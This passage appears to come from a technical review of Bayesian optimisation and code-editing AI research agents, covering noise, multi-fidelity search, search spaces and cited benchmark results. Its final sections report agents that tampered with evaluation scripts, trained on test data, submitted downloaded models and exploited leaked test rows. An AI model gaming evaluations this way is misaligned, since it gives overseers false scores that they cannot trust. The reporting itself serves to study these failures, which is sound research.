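An embedding does not have to stay fixed. Ranković and Schwaller (2025), in *GOLLuM*, trained the language model that produces the embeddings together with the Gaussian process. If $g_\phi$ is the embedding with adjustable weights $\phi$, the kernel becomes $k_\theta(g_\phi(x), g_\phi(x'))$, where $\theta$ contains the length-scale and the kernel's other parameters. Training chooses both sets to maximise the probability of the $n$ observed scores:

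$$\log p(\mathbf{y}) = -\tfrac12\left(\mathbf{y}^\top\mathbf{K}^{-1}\mathbf{y} + \log|\mathbf{K}| + n\log 2\pi\right).$$

This quantity is low when the kernel assigns high similarity to two candidates whose scores differ widely. Maximising it moves candidates with different scores apart and those with similar scores together, so scores vary more smoothly across the space as results arrive.

They tested the method on 19 chemistry problems, with candidates described in text. For one family of reactions, they measured what share of the best 5% of conditions the search found in 50 iterations after ten starting experiments. The search found 24% with a fixed embedding from the language model T5 and 43% with joint training. With a representation that chemists had designed for reactions, it found 38%. Joint training ranked first in half of the 19 problems and second in the rest.

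Ranković and Schwaller also compared 14 fixed representations to see what made one work. Success correlated at 0.92 with a measure of smoothness, the fitted length-scale divided by the average distance between candidates. The Gaussian process's accuracy in predicting scores was a weaker guide to success. This is good evidence that a useful kernel depends on the representation, and that a few dozen results can improve a poor representation.

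It is weaker evidence about code. In the main chemistry problem, every candidate combined ingredients from fixed lists of 15 reactants, 22 additives, 3 bases and 4 ligands, so the problem resembled a table of hyperparameters written out in words. Each ingredient appeared in many experiments, so training had repeated chances to learn its effect. A new edit to train.py may have no precedent in the history, and joint training cannot learn that a certain sign matters until some run has changed it.

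Current embeddings thus capture a program's general purpose and are unaffected by some superficial differences, but they often fail to reflect the small change that determines whether the program works. The evidence comes from short functions, competition entries and benchmark exercises. In a 630-line training script, a decisive edit may be an even smaller share of the text. Embedding only the edit, or a plain description of it, might help. A language model can also predict a score without a kernel.

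## How many evaluations the method needs, and what a code change costs to test

Researchers developed Bayesian optimisation for functions that are slow or expensive to evaluate, although it still needs many evaluations. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) notes that the method aims to minimise their number. Frazier's limit of a few hundred evaluations usually reflects the time each one takes, but it can also reflect money or how many questions a volunteer is willing to answer. *Bayesian Optimization in Linear Time* (2026) likewise puts a limited budget at perhaps the low to mid hundreds of evaluations.

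An evaluation may therefore be slow, as long as the budget allows enough comparable runs to fit the surrogate. The optimiser in *BOHB* (Falkner, Klein and Hutter, 2018), a relative of TPE, runs $d + 3$ random candidates before it fits its first model, where $d$ is the number of hyperparameters. For the 14 hyperparameters in train.py, that is 17 runs. A Gaussian process for the same search has 17 parameters to estimate, so 17 runs are only a minimal start. Whether one machine can complete even that many within the budget depends on how long each run takes.

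| Length of a run | Runs in 30 days | Time for the first 17 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 8,640 (288 a day) | 85 minutes |
| 2 hours | 360 | 34 hours |
| 1 day | 30 | 17 days |
| 3 months | less than one | over 4 years |

The last row roughly describes a laboratory training a large new language model, where the budget may allow only one run on the whole cluster. Falkner and colleagues considered plain Bayesian optimisation infeasible even with budgets well above one run, and observed that most people can do little more than a handful of full training runs while developing a model. Extra machines allow more runs, but when candidates run at the same time, the results of one can't be used to choose another.

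A code-editing agent can propose its first edit without any earlier evaluations, because it can draw on what the language model learned in training. It still needs runs to find out whether the edit worked.

### Telling a gain from noise

Two runs of the same script rarely give exactly the same val_bpb. The starting weights and the order of the data are usually random, and under a time limit the speed of the machine matters too. Suppose repeated runs vary with a standard deviation of $\sigma = 0.002$, and an edit truly lowers val_bpb by $\delta = 0.001$. A researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting the gain, using a test that gives a false alarm in 5% of cases where the edit does nothing. The number of runs needed for each version of the script is

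$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} = 2 \times 7.85 \times 4 \approx 63.$$

Testing both versions takes 126 runs in total, which is 10.5 hours if each run takes five minutes and about four months if each takes a day. The number of runs needed is inversely proportional to the square of the improvement, so detecting an improvement of 0.002 takes about 16 runs per version, and detecting one of 0.0005 takes about 250.

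Autoresearch keeps an edit if its score in a single run beats the incumbent's. Wijaya (2026), in *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design*, used the same rule for agents that edited a smaller version of the script. With the noise assumed here, an edit that truly improves the score by 0.001 beats a fresh run of the old script only 64% of the time, and an edit that worsens it by 0.001 still wins 36% of the time.

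The problem grows during a long search, because the incumbent's recorded score is the best so far, partly by luck. Suppose an agent tries 100 edits and none has any effect. The rule will still accept about four, and the best recorded score will end up about 0.005 below the script's true average. An edit that lowers the true average by 0.001 then has about a 2% chance of being accepted.

A surrogate that models noise discounts such luck. Suppose the true effects of edits average zero with a standard deviation of 0.001, and the incumbent's average score is well known. A single run that appears to gain 0.003 then implies an expected true gain of only

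$$0.003 \times \frac{0.001^2}{0.001^2 + 0.002^2} = 0.0006.$$

A Gaussian process can also pool evidence from neighbouring candidates. Runs at learning rates of 0.038, 0.040 and 0.042 are almost repeats of each other, so a hyperparameter search does not need 63 runs at every setting. A switch from Muon to AdamW has no such neighbours unless the agent creates them, so most of the evidence has to come from repeated runs of the same change.

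Frazier adds that almost all work on Bayesian optimisation assumes noise with the same variance for every candidate. A code change can break this assumption too. An edit that makes training less stable might widen the spread of scores without changing the average. The rule of keeping any better score would then favour that edit, because lucky runs become more frequent.

Testing every edit dozens of times would exceed most budgets. A search can instead test each edit once and repeat the test only for the few that look best. It can also shorten the first test.

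### Short runs as a first test

A lower-fidelity evaluation is an approximation of the full evaluation that takes less compute, such as a shorter run, a smaller model or a fraction of the data. Successive halving uses these evaluations to discard most candidates early. It gives every candidate a small budget, keeps the best ones, gives those a larger budget, and repeats. In *Hyperband*, Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016) give an example with 81 candidates in which each round keeps a third.

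| Round | Candidates | Units of training each | Total units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1 | 81 |
| 2 | 27 | 3 | 81 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| 4 | 3 | 27 | 81 |
| 5 | 1 | 81 | 81 |

The total is 405 units, the same as five full runs. Training all 81 candidates to the end would take $81 \times 81 = 6{,}561$ units. If the survivors can continue from where they stopped instead of starting again, the total falls from 405 to 297 units.

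A short run cannot always be continued into a longer one. Wijaya's script lowers the learning rate over the second half of each run, whatever the run's length, so a five-minute run completes the whole schedule and differs from the first five minutes of a longer run.

Successive halving works when early scores predict final ones. Li and colleagues bound how far each candidate's intermediate score can be from its final score, and this bound shrinks as training continues. Two candidates whose final scores differ by $\Delta$ can be ranked reliably once each intermediate score is within $\Delta/2$ of its final value. Before that, the worse candidate may be ahead. Candidates with similar final scores, or whose scores settle slowly, therefore need longer runs before the first cut.

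Nobody knows the width of these bands in advance, so Hyperband repeats successive halving with different numbers of starting candidates. Li and colleagues call each repetition a bracket. In their example, the five brackets start with 81, 27, 9, 6 and 5 candidates, and those with fewer candidates give each one a longer first run. The last bracket trains all five of its candidates in full, which is ordinary random search. Together, the brackets use 1,701 units, equivalent to 21 full runs, and consider 128 candidates.

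Li and colleagues tested Hyperband on three image-classification tasks with eight hyperparameters. Hyperband was more than 20 times as fast as random search on these tasks, and over ten times as fast as standard Bayesian optimisers on two of them. On the third, it found a good setting sooner, but a version of SMAC that also stopped poor runs early ended with a better one.

Hyperband draws its candidates at random and doesn't use earlier results to choose new ones. BOHB, by Falkner and colleagues, replaces most of the random draws with proposals from a TPE-like model. It always fits the model to results from the longest runs for which enough data exist, so longer runs can correct a misleading short test. Falkner and colleagues report that BOHB often found good solutions more than ten times as fast as Bayesian optimisation on full runs.

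BOHB's worst case is also bounded. Because it draws a constant fraction $\rho$ of its candidates at random, it is at most $(\text{number of brackets})/\rho$ times slower than random search, even if short runs are completely misleading. With five brackets and a third of the candidates drawn at random, the factor is 15. The bound rules out total failure, but a 15-fold slowdown is a serious problem for anyone who can do only 50 full runs. *On Hyperparameter Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms* warns that BOHB can be slower than standard Bayesian optimisation when the small tests do not represent the full ones.

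### Predicting the end of a run from its beginning

An optimiser can predict candidates' final scores instead of ranking them by their early scores. Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Bayesian Optimization for Co-optimizing LLM Training Configurations*, do this for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing language model for a particular task. Their method, JoBS, chooses both the mixture of training data from nine sources and the fine-tuning settings. A full run takes 1,000 training steps and the total budget is 50,000 steps, so ordinary Bayesian optimisation gets 50 runs.

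JoBS divides the budget differently:

1. It runs 30 varied candidates in full and records their scores along the way.
2. It trains a small neural network on these runs. The network takes a candidate's settings and its scores over the first 100 steps, and predicts its score after 1,000.
3. It spends the rest on Bayesian optimisation, stopping every run after 100 steps and using the predicted final score.

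The third stage has room for

$$\frac{50{,}000 - 30 \times 1{,}000}{100} = 200$$

runs, four times as many as ordinary Bayesian optimisation gets in total. More full runs at the start would make the predictor more accurate but leave fewer runs for the search. Chen and colleagues' theoretical analysis puts the best number between about 25 and 35.

JoBS did better than ordinary Bayesian optimisation and two multi-fidelity versions of it on all six language tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, JoBS raised accuracy from 71.9% with default settings to 86.0%. The best combination of separate methods for choosing data and settings reached 75.2%, though those methods could not use the task scores as feedback.

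Chen and colleagues found that scores for some data mixtures fell as training continued. Older methods for extrapolating learning curves often assume that more training always helps, but Chen and colleagues' network can learn such declines from the 30 full runs. Its remaining errors looked roughly normally distributed, so the Gaussian process treats them as measurement noise.

That last step is the weak one for a code change, because its errors can be systematic, and systematic errors do not average out over many runs as noise does. If an edit slows early learning but improves the final score, a predictor trained on runs without the edit will underrate it every time, however often the short test is repeated. The network also takes a fixed list of settings as input, and that list has no entry for a new attention routine.

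### When five minutes and two hours disagree

Some edits can help only late in training or at large scale. Stronger regularisation, for example, mainly helps once a model has trained on the same text often enough to start memorising it, and a better way of exchanging data between processors has no effect on a single processor. Other edits look best in short runs. Making each step faster helps a model that has barely begun to learn much more than one that has nearly stopped improving.

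Short runs can also mislead in hyperparameter search, since a high learning rate may give better results early in training but worse results later. But every candidate in a hyperparameter search runs the same program, so a few full runs can show how short-run results relate to long-run results. Each code change can alter that relation. Hyperband's theory also assumes that candidates' scores come from a distribution that stays the same throughout the search, as Li and colleagues note, but an agent that learns from earlier results keeps changing the distribution of its proposals.

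Wijaya checked how well the five-minute test predicts the results of longer training. The study trained 20 randomly drawn network architectures, each with three to eight layers, on molecules written as strings of characters, once for five minutes and again for two hours. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.54, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

If the scores are roughly jointly normal, a rank correlation of 0.54 means that about three pairs in ten change order between five minutes and two hours. A search that kept the best third after five minutes would discard the architecture that scores best at two hours about one time in four. With only 20 architectures, correlations from about 0.1 to 0.8 would fit the data.

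Wijaya concludes that five-minute runs can identify large improvements but cannot rank similar architectures. That seems right, and most edits in a long search are small ones that such runs could not rank. However, Wijaya checked this only on molecules, although the study also searched on proteins and English text, and used architectures from a random generator rather than an agent. Karpathy successfully transferred changes to a larger model, which is evidence against Wijaya's conclusion, but he tested the changes together, so some may have contributed nothing.

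A search over code can, like BOHB, give results from longer runs precedence over results from shorter ones. This requires reserving part of the budget for full runs of edits that the short test ranked in the middle, because full runs of only the top-ranked edits would never reveal good edits that the short test ranked too low.

### A bug or a bad idea

Changing a learning rate requires no new code and almost never introduces a bug. A code change has to be written, and often repaired, before its effect can be measured. The cost can be small. Wijaya estimates that 100 five-minute experiments cost about $3.67 in processor time and $1.50 in language-model fees. *From Token Bills to Benchmark Weeks* (Zheng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a more expensive case, in which agents write complete data systems, such as the software that stores and retrieves records for a website. This can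 use billions of tokens for planning, coding, criticism and repair.

Errors in the code also make a poor result harder to interpret. Suppose 20% of an agent's ideas are good, and it implements half of all ideas correctly. Only a good idea with a correct implementation improves the score. After one failure, the probability that the idea was good is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.5}{0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8} = 0.11.$$

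With flawless code, a failure would have reduced the probability that the idea is good to zero. A crash may provide even less evidence against the idea. If buggy code crashes equally often for good and bad ideas, the probability stays at 20%, so the agent should usually repair the program before judging the idea.

Bayesian optimisation has two standard ways of handling failed runs. The simpler one records a penalty value, such as the val_bpb of 100 that Ferreira and colleagues assigned to runs that ran out of memory. A milder penalty, for instance the worst score from any completed run, distorts a Gaussian process less. The other way is to fit a second model, a feasibility model, that predicts whether a candidate will run at all. The search then ranks candidates by

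$$\mathrm{EI}(x) \times P(\text{the run completes} \mid x).$$

In the earlier learning-rate example, the rate of 0.1 had an expected improvement of 0.160 and the rate of 0.001 had 0.073. If the higher rate had only a 40% chance of completing its run, its expected improvement would fall to 0.064 and the optimiser would choose the lower rate.

Both approaches treat failure as a property of the candidate. This suits memory limits, because a network that is too deep to fit in the processor's memory will fail every time, and so will slightly deeper ones. A feasibility model can learn that boundary from a few crashes. But when a program crashes because of a misspelt variable name, similar programs may still work. The corrected version is one character away and may be the best program found so far, yet a model that learned to avoid programs similar to the one that crashed would steer the search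 away from the corrected version.

Programs allow some very quick tests that hyperparameters don't need. In *Barbarians at the Gate* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an evaluator for one task first checks a program's syntax and whether it has the required inputs and outputs, and measures only valid programs. For train.py, a comparable first test would be a single training step, which takes seconds and catches most crashes.

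Zheng and colleagues propose a "pre-critic", a language model that reads a finished program and decides whether to measure it. It would not see the reasoning of the agent that wrote the program, because models tend to favour their own work. The right threshold for measuring a program depends on how much worse it is to discard an improvement than to waste a measurement, or the reverse. Zheng and colleagues leave open whether language models can make this judgement well enough to be useful.

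### What the log adds to the score

Standard Bayesian optimisation reduces the result of each experiment to one number, which leaves out information in the log that often distinguishes a bug from a bad idea. For example, an error message identifies the line that failed, and a training curve shows whether the model collapsed at the start or was still improving when time ran out.

Karagözlü, Sonker and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Optimization with Rich Auxiliary Information via LLMs*, return the lost information to the search through a language model. In their main method, AuxBO-Evolve, the language model reads the history, including the extra information, and names several places where the best setting might lie. The program turns these into a probability density $\pi_t(x)$ and chooses the next candidate by maximising

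$$\alpha(x)\,\pi_t(x)^{\beta/t},$$

where $\alpha$ is an ordinary acquisition function, $t$ is the number of runs so far and $\beta$ sets the strength of the advice. The exponent shrinks as runs accumulate. With $\beta = 3$, a setting that the language model considers a hundred times less likely than another has its relative value cut to 6% after five runs, but only to 63% after 30. Wrong advice therefore does limited damage in a long search.

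The tests covered four tasks of tuning small neural networks, with training and validation measures as the extra information. The method did better than an ordinary Gaussian process and two earlier methods that use language models. It also beat a version in which the language model gave its advice only once, before any runs, so the gain did not come only from prior knowledge. Giving the two earlier methods the same information made little difference to their results, so the information apparently helps only when the search has a suitable way to use it.

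A second test used records of 281 experiments at the DIII-D fusion reactor, where the aim was to delay an instability in the plasma. The operators logged problems such as failed actuators. These are like bugs in code, because the setting may have been good even though the equipment did not deliver it. AuxBO-Evolve had the lowest median regret over ten repetitions of the methods tested.

In all these tests, the candidates were settings from a fixed list. Code-editing agents already read logs as they work, and Ning and colleagues' study of specialist agents suggests that a shared record of crashes and timings helps them. The AuxBO results show that a search can use such information and still keep a surrogate with explicit uncertainty.

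### Where checking is nearly free

Many of the clearest successes of program search have been on problems where a computer can check a candidate in seconds or minutes. Cheng and colleagues applied program search to computer systems research, which covers networks, databases and job scheduling. For most of their 11 tasks they used OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve. The table shows five of the tasks, with the average time per candidate calculated from the totals.

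| Task | Candidates | Total time | Time per candidate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling jobs on cheap but unreliable cloud machines | 400 | 5 hours | 45 seconds | 7% more savings than the best published method |
| Placing AI models on processors | 70 | 40 minutes | 34 seconds | 18.5% cheaper than the published method |
| Repairing faulty network measurements | 300 | 8 hours | 1.6 minutes | 9% better repair score than the published method |
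| Moving data between clouds | 100 | 1 hour | 36 seconds | equal to the best published cost |
| Compressing a model's weights | 200 | 12 hours | 3.6 minutes | similar size, 14.2% worse prediction error |

None of the 11 searches cost more than $20. The times don't include the hours or days researchers spent preparing the problem and the evaluator.

Cheng and colleagues give several reasons why the field suits this approach. Speed and cost are easy to measure, and it is usually easy to confirm that a new scheduler still runs every job. The code that has to change is often short. Many problems have a simulator that runs far faster than the real system.

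Fast evaluation matters because good programs can appear late in a search. In the cloud-scheduling task, the best program was candidate 389 of 400. Reaching it at one evaluation a day would have taken almost 13 months. Earlier candidates had introduced parts of the final policy, such as tracking how often the cheap machines were available, so a much shorter search would probably have ended with a weaker program.

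A simulator is a lower-fidelity version of the real system, and a search can favour code changes that score well only because of the simulator's errors. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), a follow-up to the work of Cheng and colleagues, says that building inexpensive but faithful simulators for complex systems is "far from trivial".

The work of Zheng and colleagues shows that checking can be slow even in systems research. Measuring one of their data systems under different loads took about four hours, and the search ran for weeks. At that rate, 389 candidates would take 65 days. Fast tests also missed serious errors. One search with a budget of $50 produced a fast storage system that sometimes lost updates, and another produced a program with an undetected timing error between parallel processes. If measuring speed takes a minute but establishing correctness takes a day, the full evaluation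 still takes more than a day.

*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws the same contrast between fields. In mathematics and program search, verifying a candidate costs almost nothing, and methods that generate and score many candidates have improved bounds on problems that had been open for decades. Biomedical experiments are slow and expensive, and their results are often only partly informative, so the feedback an agent receives is sparse, delayed and noisy.

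Better language models may reduce the number of candidates a search needs, as Zheng and colleagues accept, but they will not reduce the measurement needed to confirm a gain. A stronger agent might have found the cloud-scheduling policy in 40 attempts instead of 389. But if an edit to train.py gains 0.001 and the noise is 0.002, confirming the gain still takes 126 runs, whichever model proposed the edit.

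## Search spaces and measurements that must be fixed in advance

Before a Bayesian optimiser starts, its user has to define the set of candidates, and the measurement must mean the same thing throughout the search. A code-editing agent can write candidates that nobody defined in advance. But some of its edits change what earlier scores mean, and others can raise the score without improving the model.

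### Choosing from a known set

In every round, a Bayesian optimiser solves

$$x_{n+1} = \arg\max_{x \in X} \alpha_n(x),$$

where $\alpha_n$ is the acquisition function after $n$ runs and $X$ is the search space. The answer is always a member of $X$. Ferreira and colleagues let MATRIX_LR range from 0.005 to 0.2, so their optimisers could never try 0.3, even if every result suggested that higher was better.

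Removing the limits does not help, because a Gaussian process returns to its prior far from the data. In the earlier learning-rate example, expected improvement is 0.083 far from all past runs, whether the learning rate is a billion or a billionth. Once expected improvement near the incumbent falls below 0.083, maximising it would lead to one of these absurd rates.

A more careful approach starts with a modest range and widens it during the search, for instance whenever the best value found so far is near a limit. This can correct a badly chosen range, but doubling the range of all 14 hyperparameters in train.py makes the search space $2^{14} = 16{,}384$ times as large. Widening the ranges also adds new values only for hyperparameters already on the list.

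### From longer lists to programs

A search space can include a choice of optimiser, with conditional hyperparameters that apply only when the search selects a particular one, such as Muon. SMAC can search such a space, but someone still has to write the code for each optimiser and specify which hyperparameters belong to it.

Auto-WEKA, from 2013, extended this idea to the choice of the learning algorithm itself. If $A_1, \dots, A_m$ are the available algorithms, $\Lambda_j$ is the set of permitted settings for $A_j$, and $L$ is the validation error, the problem is to find

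$$(j^*, \lambda^*) = \arg\min_{1 \le j \le m,\; \lambda \in \Lambda_j} L(A_j, \lambda).$$

Auto-WEKA searched over the 27 basic classifiers in the WEKA software package, plus ways of combining them and of selecting input features. This gave 786 hyperparameters, most of them inactive in any one run. Auto-sklearn followed in 2015 with 15 classifiers, 18 methods for preparing the data and 110 hyperparameters. It also started each search from settings that had worked on similar data sets. In both systems, people had programmed every algorithm and preparation step before the search began.

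In neural architecture search, the number of candidates can be enormous. DARTS, a well-known method from 2018, builds a network from two kinds of repeated cell, each with four internal nodes. Every node takes two inputs from earlier points in the network and applies one of seven operations to each. The four nodes have 1, 3, 6 and 10 possible pairs of inputs, so the number of designs is

$$\bigl(1 \times 3 \times 6 \times 10 \times 7^{8}\bigr)^2 \approx 10^{18}.$$

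All $10^{18}$ of these networks are built from the same seven operations, so none contains a useful operation outside that set. *AutoResearch-RL* (Jain, Yadav and Kotian, 2026) makes the related criticism that architecture search draws from a hand-written grammar and usually keeps the training recipe constant.

AutoML-Zero removed most of these restrictions. Its programs began empty, and random mutation filled them with basic mathematical operations. The search rediscovered small neural networks trained by gradient descent. People still chose about 65 operations, a layout of three functions (for setting up, predicting and learning) and the tasks that determined the score. With so few restrictions, good programs could be as rare as one in a trillion, even on simple tasks.

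| Method | What the search can choose | What a person writes beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Expanding bounds | values outside the original ranges | the hyperparameters and the rule for widening |
| Conditional hyperparameters | an option and its own settings | code for every option, and the conditions |
| Auto-WEKA, auto-sklearn | the algorithm, data preparation and settings | all the algorithms and their ranges |
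| Neural architecture search | how to connect the parts of a network | the parts, the rules for connecting them and usually the training recipe |
| AutoML-Zero | a complete learning algorithm | the basic operations, the layout and the tasks |
| Code-editing agent | any edit the language model can write | the files open to editing, the evaluator and the limits |

### Counting edits

A language model writes code as a sequence of tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible edits of 20 tokens is

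$$50{,}000^{20} = 5^{20} \times 10^{80} \approx 10^{94}.$$

No program can calculate an acquisition value for every possible code change. Size alone does not explain the difficulty, because a numerical search space can be even larger. A computer can represent about $2.4 \times 10^{16}$ different numbers between 0.005 and 0.2, the range of MATRIX_LR, so six settings with that range have about $10^{98}$ combinations.

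A numerical optimiser can search a large range because nearly every point in it is a sensible candidate and nearby points have similar acquisition values, so the optimiser can start anywhere and move towards higher values. In code, most sequences of 20 tokens are invalid, and changing one token of a good edit usually breaks it. A search over code changes therefore needs a way to generate plausible edits before an acquisition function, or an agent's judgement, can choose among them.

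The generator then determines which candidates the search considers. Suppose a language model writes a particular good edit with probability $q$ on each proposal. As with random search, the chance that the edit appears at least once in $m$ proposals is $1 - (1 - q)^m$.

If $q$ is one in 10,000, the chance that the model writes a given edit at least once is 1% in a night of 100 experiments and 7% in 700, the length of Karpathy's best-known search. A better acquisition function cannot raise these figures, since it only ranks edits the model has already written. In practice, $q$ changes as the model reads the results, but the search still excludes any edit the model would never write.

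The largest set of published experiments on this point comes from Arbor, a system introduced in *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (Jin, Hu and colleagues, June 2026). A coordinating agent keeps a tree of hypotheses, with broad directions near the root and specific changes further down. Other agents each test one change in a separate copy of the code. The coordinator summarises the lessons from each branch and uses them to propose the next changes.

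In one task, Arbor edited autoresearch's train.py. Of 150 experiments, 15 beat the starting script on the development score and nine entered the final version. One typical proposal, to try three lengths for the phase in which the learning rate declines, was ordinary tuning. Another was to stop sharing weights between the model's input and output layers. Jin and colleagues report that such single changes eventually brought little gain and that a larger algorithmic change was needed, but the tree did not produce one. In general, they found that Arbor was good at concrete refinements but less reliable when progress required a new way of looking at the problem.

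The edits an agent is likely to write can depend on how the system presents past results, as well as on the language model. On MLE-Bench Lite, a collection of past machine-learning competitions, Arbor reached medal level in 82% of cases. When the researchers stopped it from passing lessons up the tree, the figure fell to 55%.

### When old results describe a different function

Let $f_c(x)$ be the score of hyperparameters $x$ when the rest of the program is $c$. An ordinary hyperparameter search keeps $c$ constant, so every run provides evidence about the same function. If an agent switches the optimiser from Muon to AdamW, the program becomes $c'$. The function to optimise is now $f_{c'}$, but the earlier learning-rate results describe $f_c$.

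Suppose a learning rate of 0.01 scored 1 before the switch and 0.2 after it. A Gaussian process whose only input is the learning rate then has two different scores for the same candidate. If the model assumes no measurement noise, the two corresponding rows of $\mathbf{K}$ are identical, so $\mathbf{K}$ cannot be inverted and the model cannot make a prediction. If it assumes a little noise, it predicts about 0.6, which is wrong for both programs.

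Discarding the old results avoids the error but requires many more runs. If each restart needed 17 runs before the first model could be fitted, as with BOHB, restarting after each of the nine changes that Arbor adopted would take $9 \times 17 = 153$ runs, slightly more than Arbor's whole search.

A less wasteful method includes the version of the program in the kernel:

$$k\bigl((c, x), (c', x')\bigr) = \rho_{cc'}\, k(x, x'),$$

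where $\rho_{cc'}$ is the correlation between the two versions' scores at the same setting. Even if the search knew the old function perfectly, this would remove only a fraction $\rho_{cc'}^2$ of the uncertainty about the new one. With $\rho_{cc'} = 0.5$, that is a quarter. The old results are worth most when an edit lowers val_bpb by the same amount at every setting, because a single new run then reveals the shift. They are worth least when the edit moves the best settings, as a change of optimiser does. A speed-up can also move them, because under a five-minute limit the model completes more training steps.

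Nobody knows $\rho_{cc'}$ for a new edit in advance. Estimating it requires running the new program at settings already tried with the old one, which uses up some of the saving.

An agent's written notes go out of date in the same way. Arbor's coordinator receives lessons from abandoned branches as constraints on new proposals. A note that a high learning rate failed may no longer hold after the optimiser changes. Jin and colleagues list ways of returning to suspended branches as future work. A language model can at least read that a result predates the change, if the note records which version of the program produced it.

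### Nine laws, or nine and more

The best controlled test of extending a fixed list comes from chemistry rather than training code. *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) describes a system that tries to find the law governing the speed of a simulated chemical reaction. The system sets seven experimental conditions, including four concentrations, the temperature and the acidity, and observes the reaction rate. Of the 57 simulated reactions, nine follow a standard law and 48 combine several effects.

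The system starts with three observations and then repeats this cycle:

1. Fit the constants of every candidate law to the data.
2. Give each law $m$ a weight proportional to $e^{-\mathrm{BIC}_m/2}$. The Bayesian information criterion is $\mathrm{BIC}_m = N \ln(\mathrm{RSS}_m/N) + C_m \ln N$, where $N$ is the number of observations, $\mathrm{RSS}_m$ the sum of squared errors and $C_m$ the number of fitted constants. Laws that fit badly or have many constants get little weight.
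3. Choose the conditions $a$ where the laws disagree most, by maximising
$$V(a) = \sum_m w_m\bigl(\mu_m(a) - \bar\mu(a)\bigr)^2,$$
where $w_m$ is a law's weight, $\mu_m(a)$ its prediction and $\bar\mu(a)$ the weighted average prediction.
4. Run the experiment and add the result to the data.

In one version, the candidates were always the nine standard laws. In the other, a language model could propose up to 12 more at the start and six more whenever the best law fitted poorly. Both versions chose experiments in the same way. A run passed if the final law predicted new experiments to within a set error.

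| Reactions | Increase in pass rate from allowing new laws, after 15 observations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 57 | 33.3 points | 22.8 to 43.9 |
| The 48 whose law was not on the list | 39.6 points | 27.8 to 51.4 |
| The 9 whose law was on the list | 0 (both versions always passed) | |

A fixed list fails when every law on it is wrong, because the weights still add up to one and more data shifts the weight towards the least bad law. Once that law has nearly all the weight, $V(a)$ is close to zero everywhere, although the predictions may be poor. The system cannot detect this from the weights alone, so it also has to check how well its best law fits the data.

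Even when new laws were allowed, about a fifth of runs with 25 observations failed. Some successful laws were also more complicated than the true ones. For one reaction, the system found the correct formula multiplied by three unnecessary factors, which did little harm to its predictions. The comparison also combines the effects of the initial and later proposals, so it does not show how much of the combined effect came from responding to poor fits.

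This is good evidence that extending the list of explanations helps when the true one is missing and does little harm when it is already there. It is weaker evidence about programs such as train.py, because the language model added explanations while the set of possible experiments stayed the same seven-dimensional box. Each law was also a short formula that a computer could fit to existing data in moments, whereas testing an edit to train.py takes a new training run.

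### Edits that change the measurement

A Bayesian optimiser for train.py returns 14 values, none of which can alter the code that computes val_bpb, but an agent that edits a pipeline may be able to alter that code. In autoresearch, the function that computes the score is in a file the agent is not allowed to edit, but train.py prints the result, so an edit to train.py could make it print a lower number without changing the protected file. Less blatantly, an agent with access to the evaluation code could shorten the validation text or drop the difficult parts.

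*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) measured how often this happens when agents can edit the evaluation code. The agents tried to improve models for credit risk, image classification and sentence sentiment. Their instructions asked only for a better score and did not mention the evaluator, but in half of the runs the agent tried to change the evaluation script or how it reported the score. These changes had no effect when the researchers calculated the score with a clean external copy of the script.

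The language models were small and weak (one was TinyLlama), and any edit to the evaluation script counted as an attempt, so some attempts may have been clumsy rather than strategic. This matters little for the search, because a false improvement becomes the new incumbent either way.

### Test data that leaks into training

A score on unseen data is informative only if the data really is unseen. An agent that can read the test answers can train on them, or build the test items into a prompt or a lookup table.

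*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten hours on one processor to improve a raw language model's score on a chosen test. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions, and others by downloading a finished model and submitting it as their own work. Submitting a finished model would raise the score substantially, since the official finished models averaged 51.1% and the best agent averaged 23.2%. A language-model judge looked for both kinds of cheating, and any run it caught received the raw model's score.

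Leakage can also be a property of the data, where protecting the evaluator makes no difference. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, built three prediction tasks with a read-only evaluator and a deliberate flaw in the public test data. In one task, each row belongs to an entity $e$, such as a user or a device, and the value to predict is

$$y = \beta^\top x + b_e + \text{noise}.$$

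The first term depends on the features $x$, so a model can learn it. The offset $b_e$ is random for each entity. Because the same entities appear in the training data and the public test, an agent can look up each entity's average and get an excellent score on the public test. The hidden test contains only new entities, so the lookup is useless there. In the second task, the public test rows have near-copies in the training data. In the third, the labels are coin flips, so no method can beat 50% without cheating.

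Seven agents, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, exploited the flaw in 57.1% of runs, according to two language-model judges. The rate was 82.5% in the entity task, 72.5% in the task with near-copies and 16.3% in the coin-flip task. In the two tasks scored by prediction error, the median gap between the public and hidden errors was 1.005 for runs that exploited the flaw and 0.012 for the others.

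Looking up an entity's average is arguably sensible modelling if the same users will return, and half of the runs received no warning against it. The instructions for the other half explicitly warned against leakage, duplicates and overlapping entities, but the rate fell only from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the reduction, with its rate falling from 62.2% to 37.8%. Six of the seven agents also showed in most of their offending runs that they had noticed the shortcut. A warning was not enough for these models, though newer ones may do better.

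A Bayesian optimiser could also exploit the near-copies. If it tuned how many of the most similar training rows a model predicts from, it would choose very few, because that gives the best public score. A fixed search space prevents the optimiser from changing the measurement, but does not correct a measurement that was already flawed.

### Selecting lucky seeds

The random seed determines a run's starting weights and often the order of its data. If the seed is in the editable file, changing it is an edit like any other. With the noise assumed earlier, a standard deviation of 0.002, trying ten seeds on an unchanged script would lower the best val_bpb by about 0.003 on average, but the next run with a fresh seed would lose that gain.

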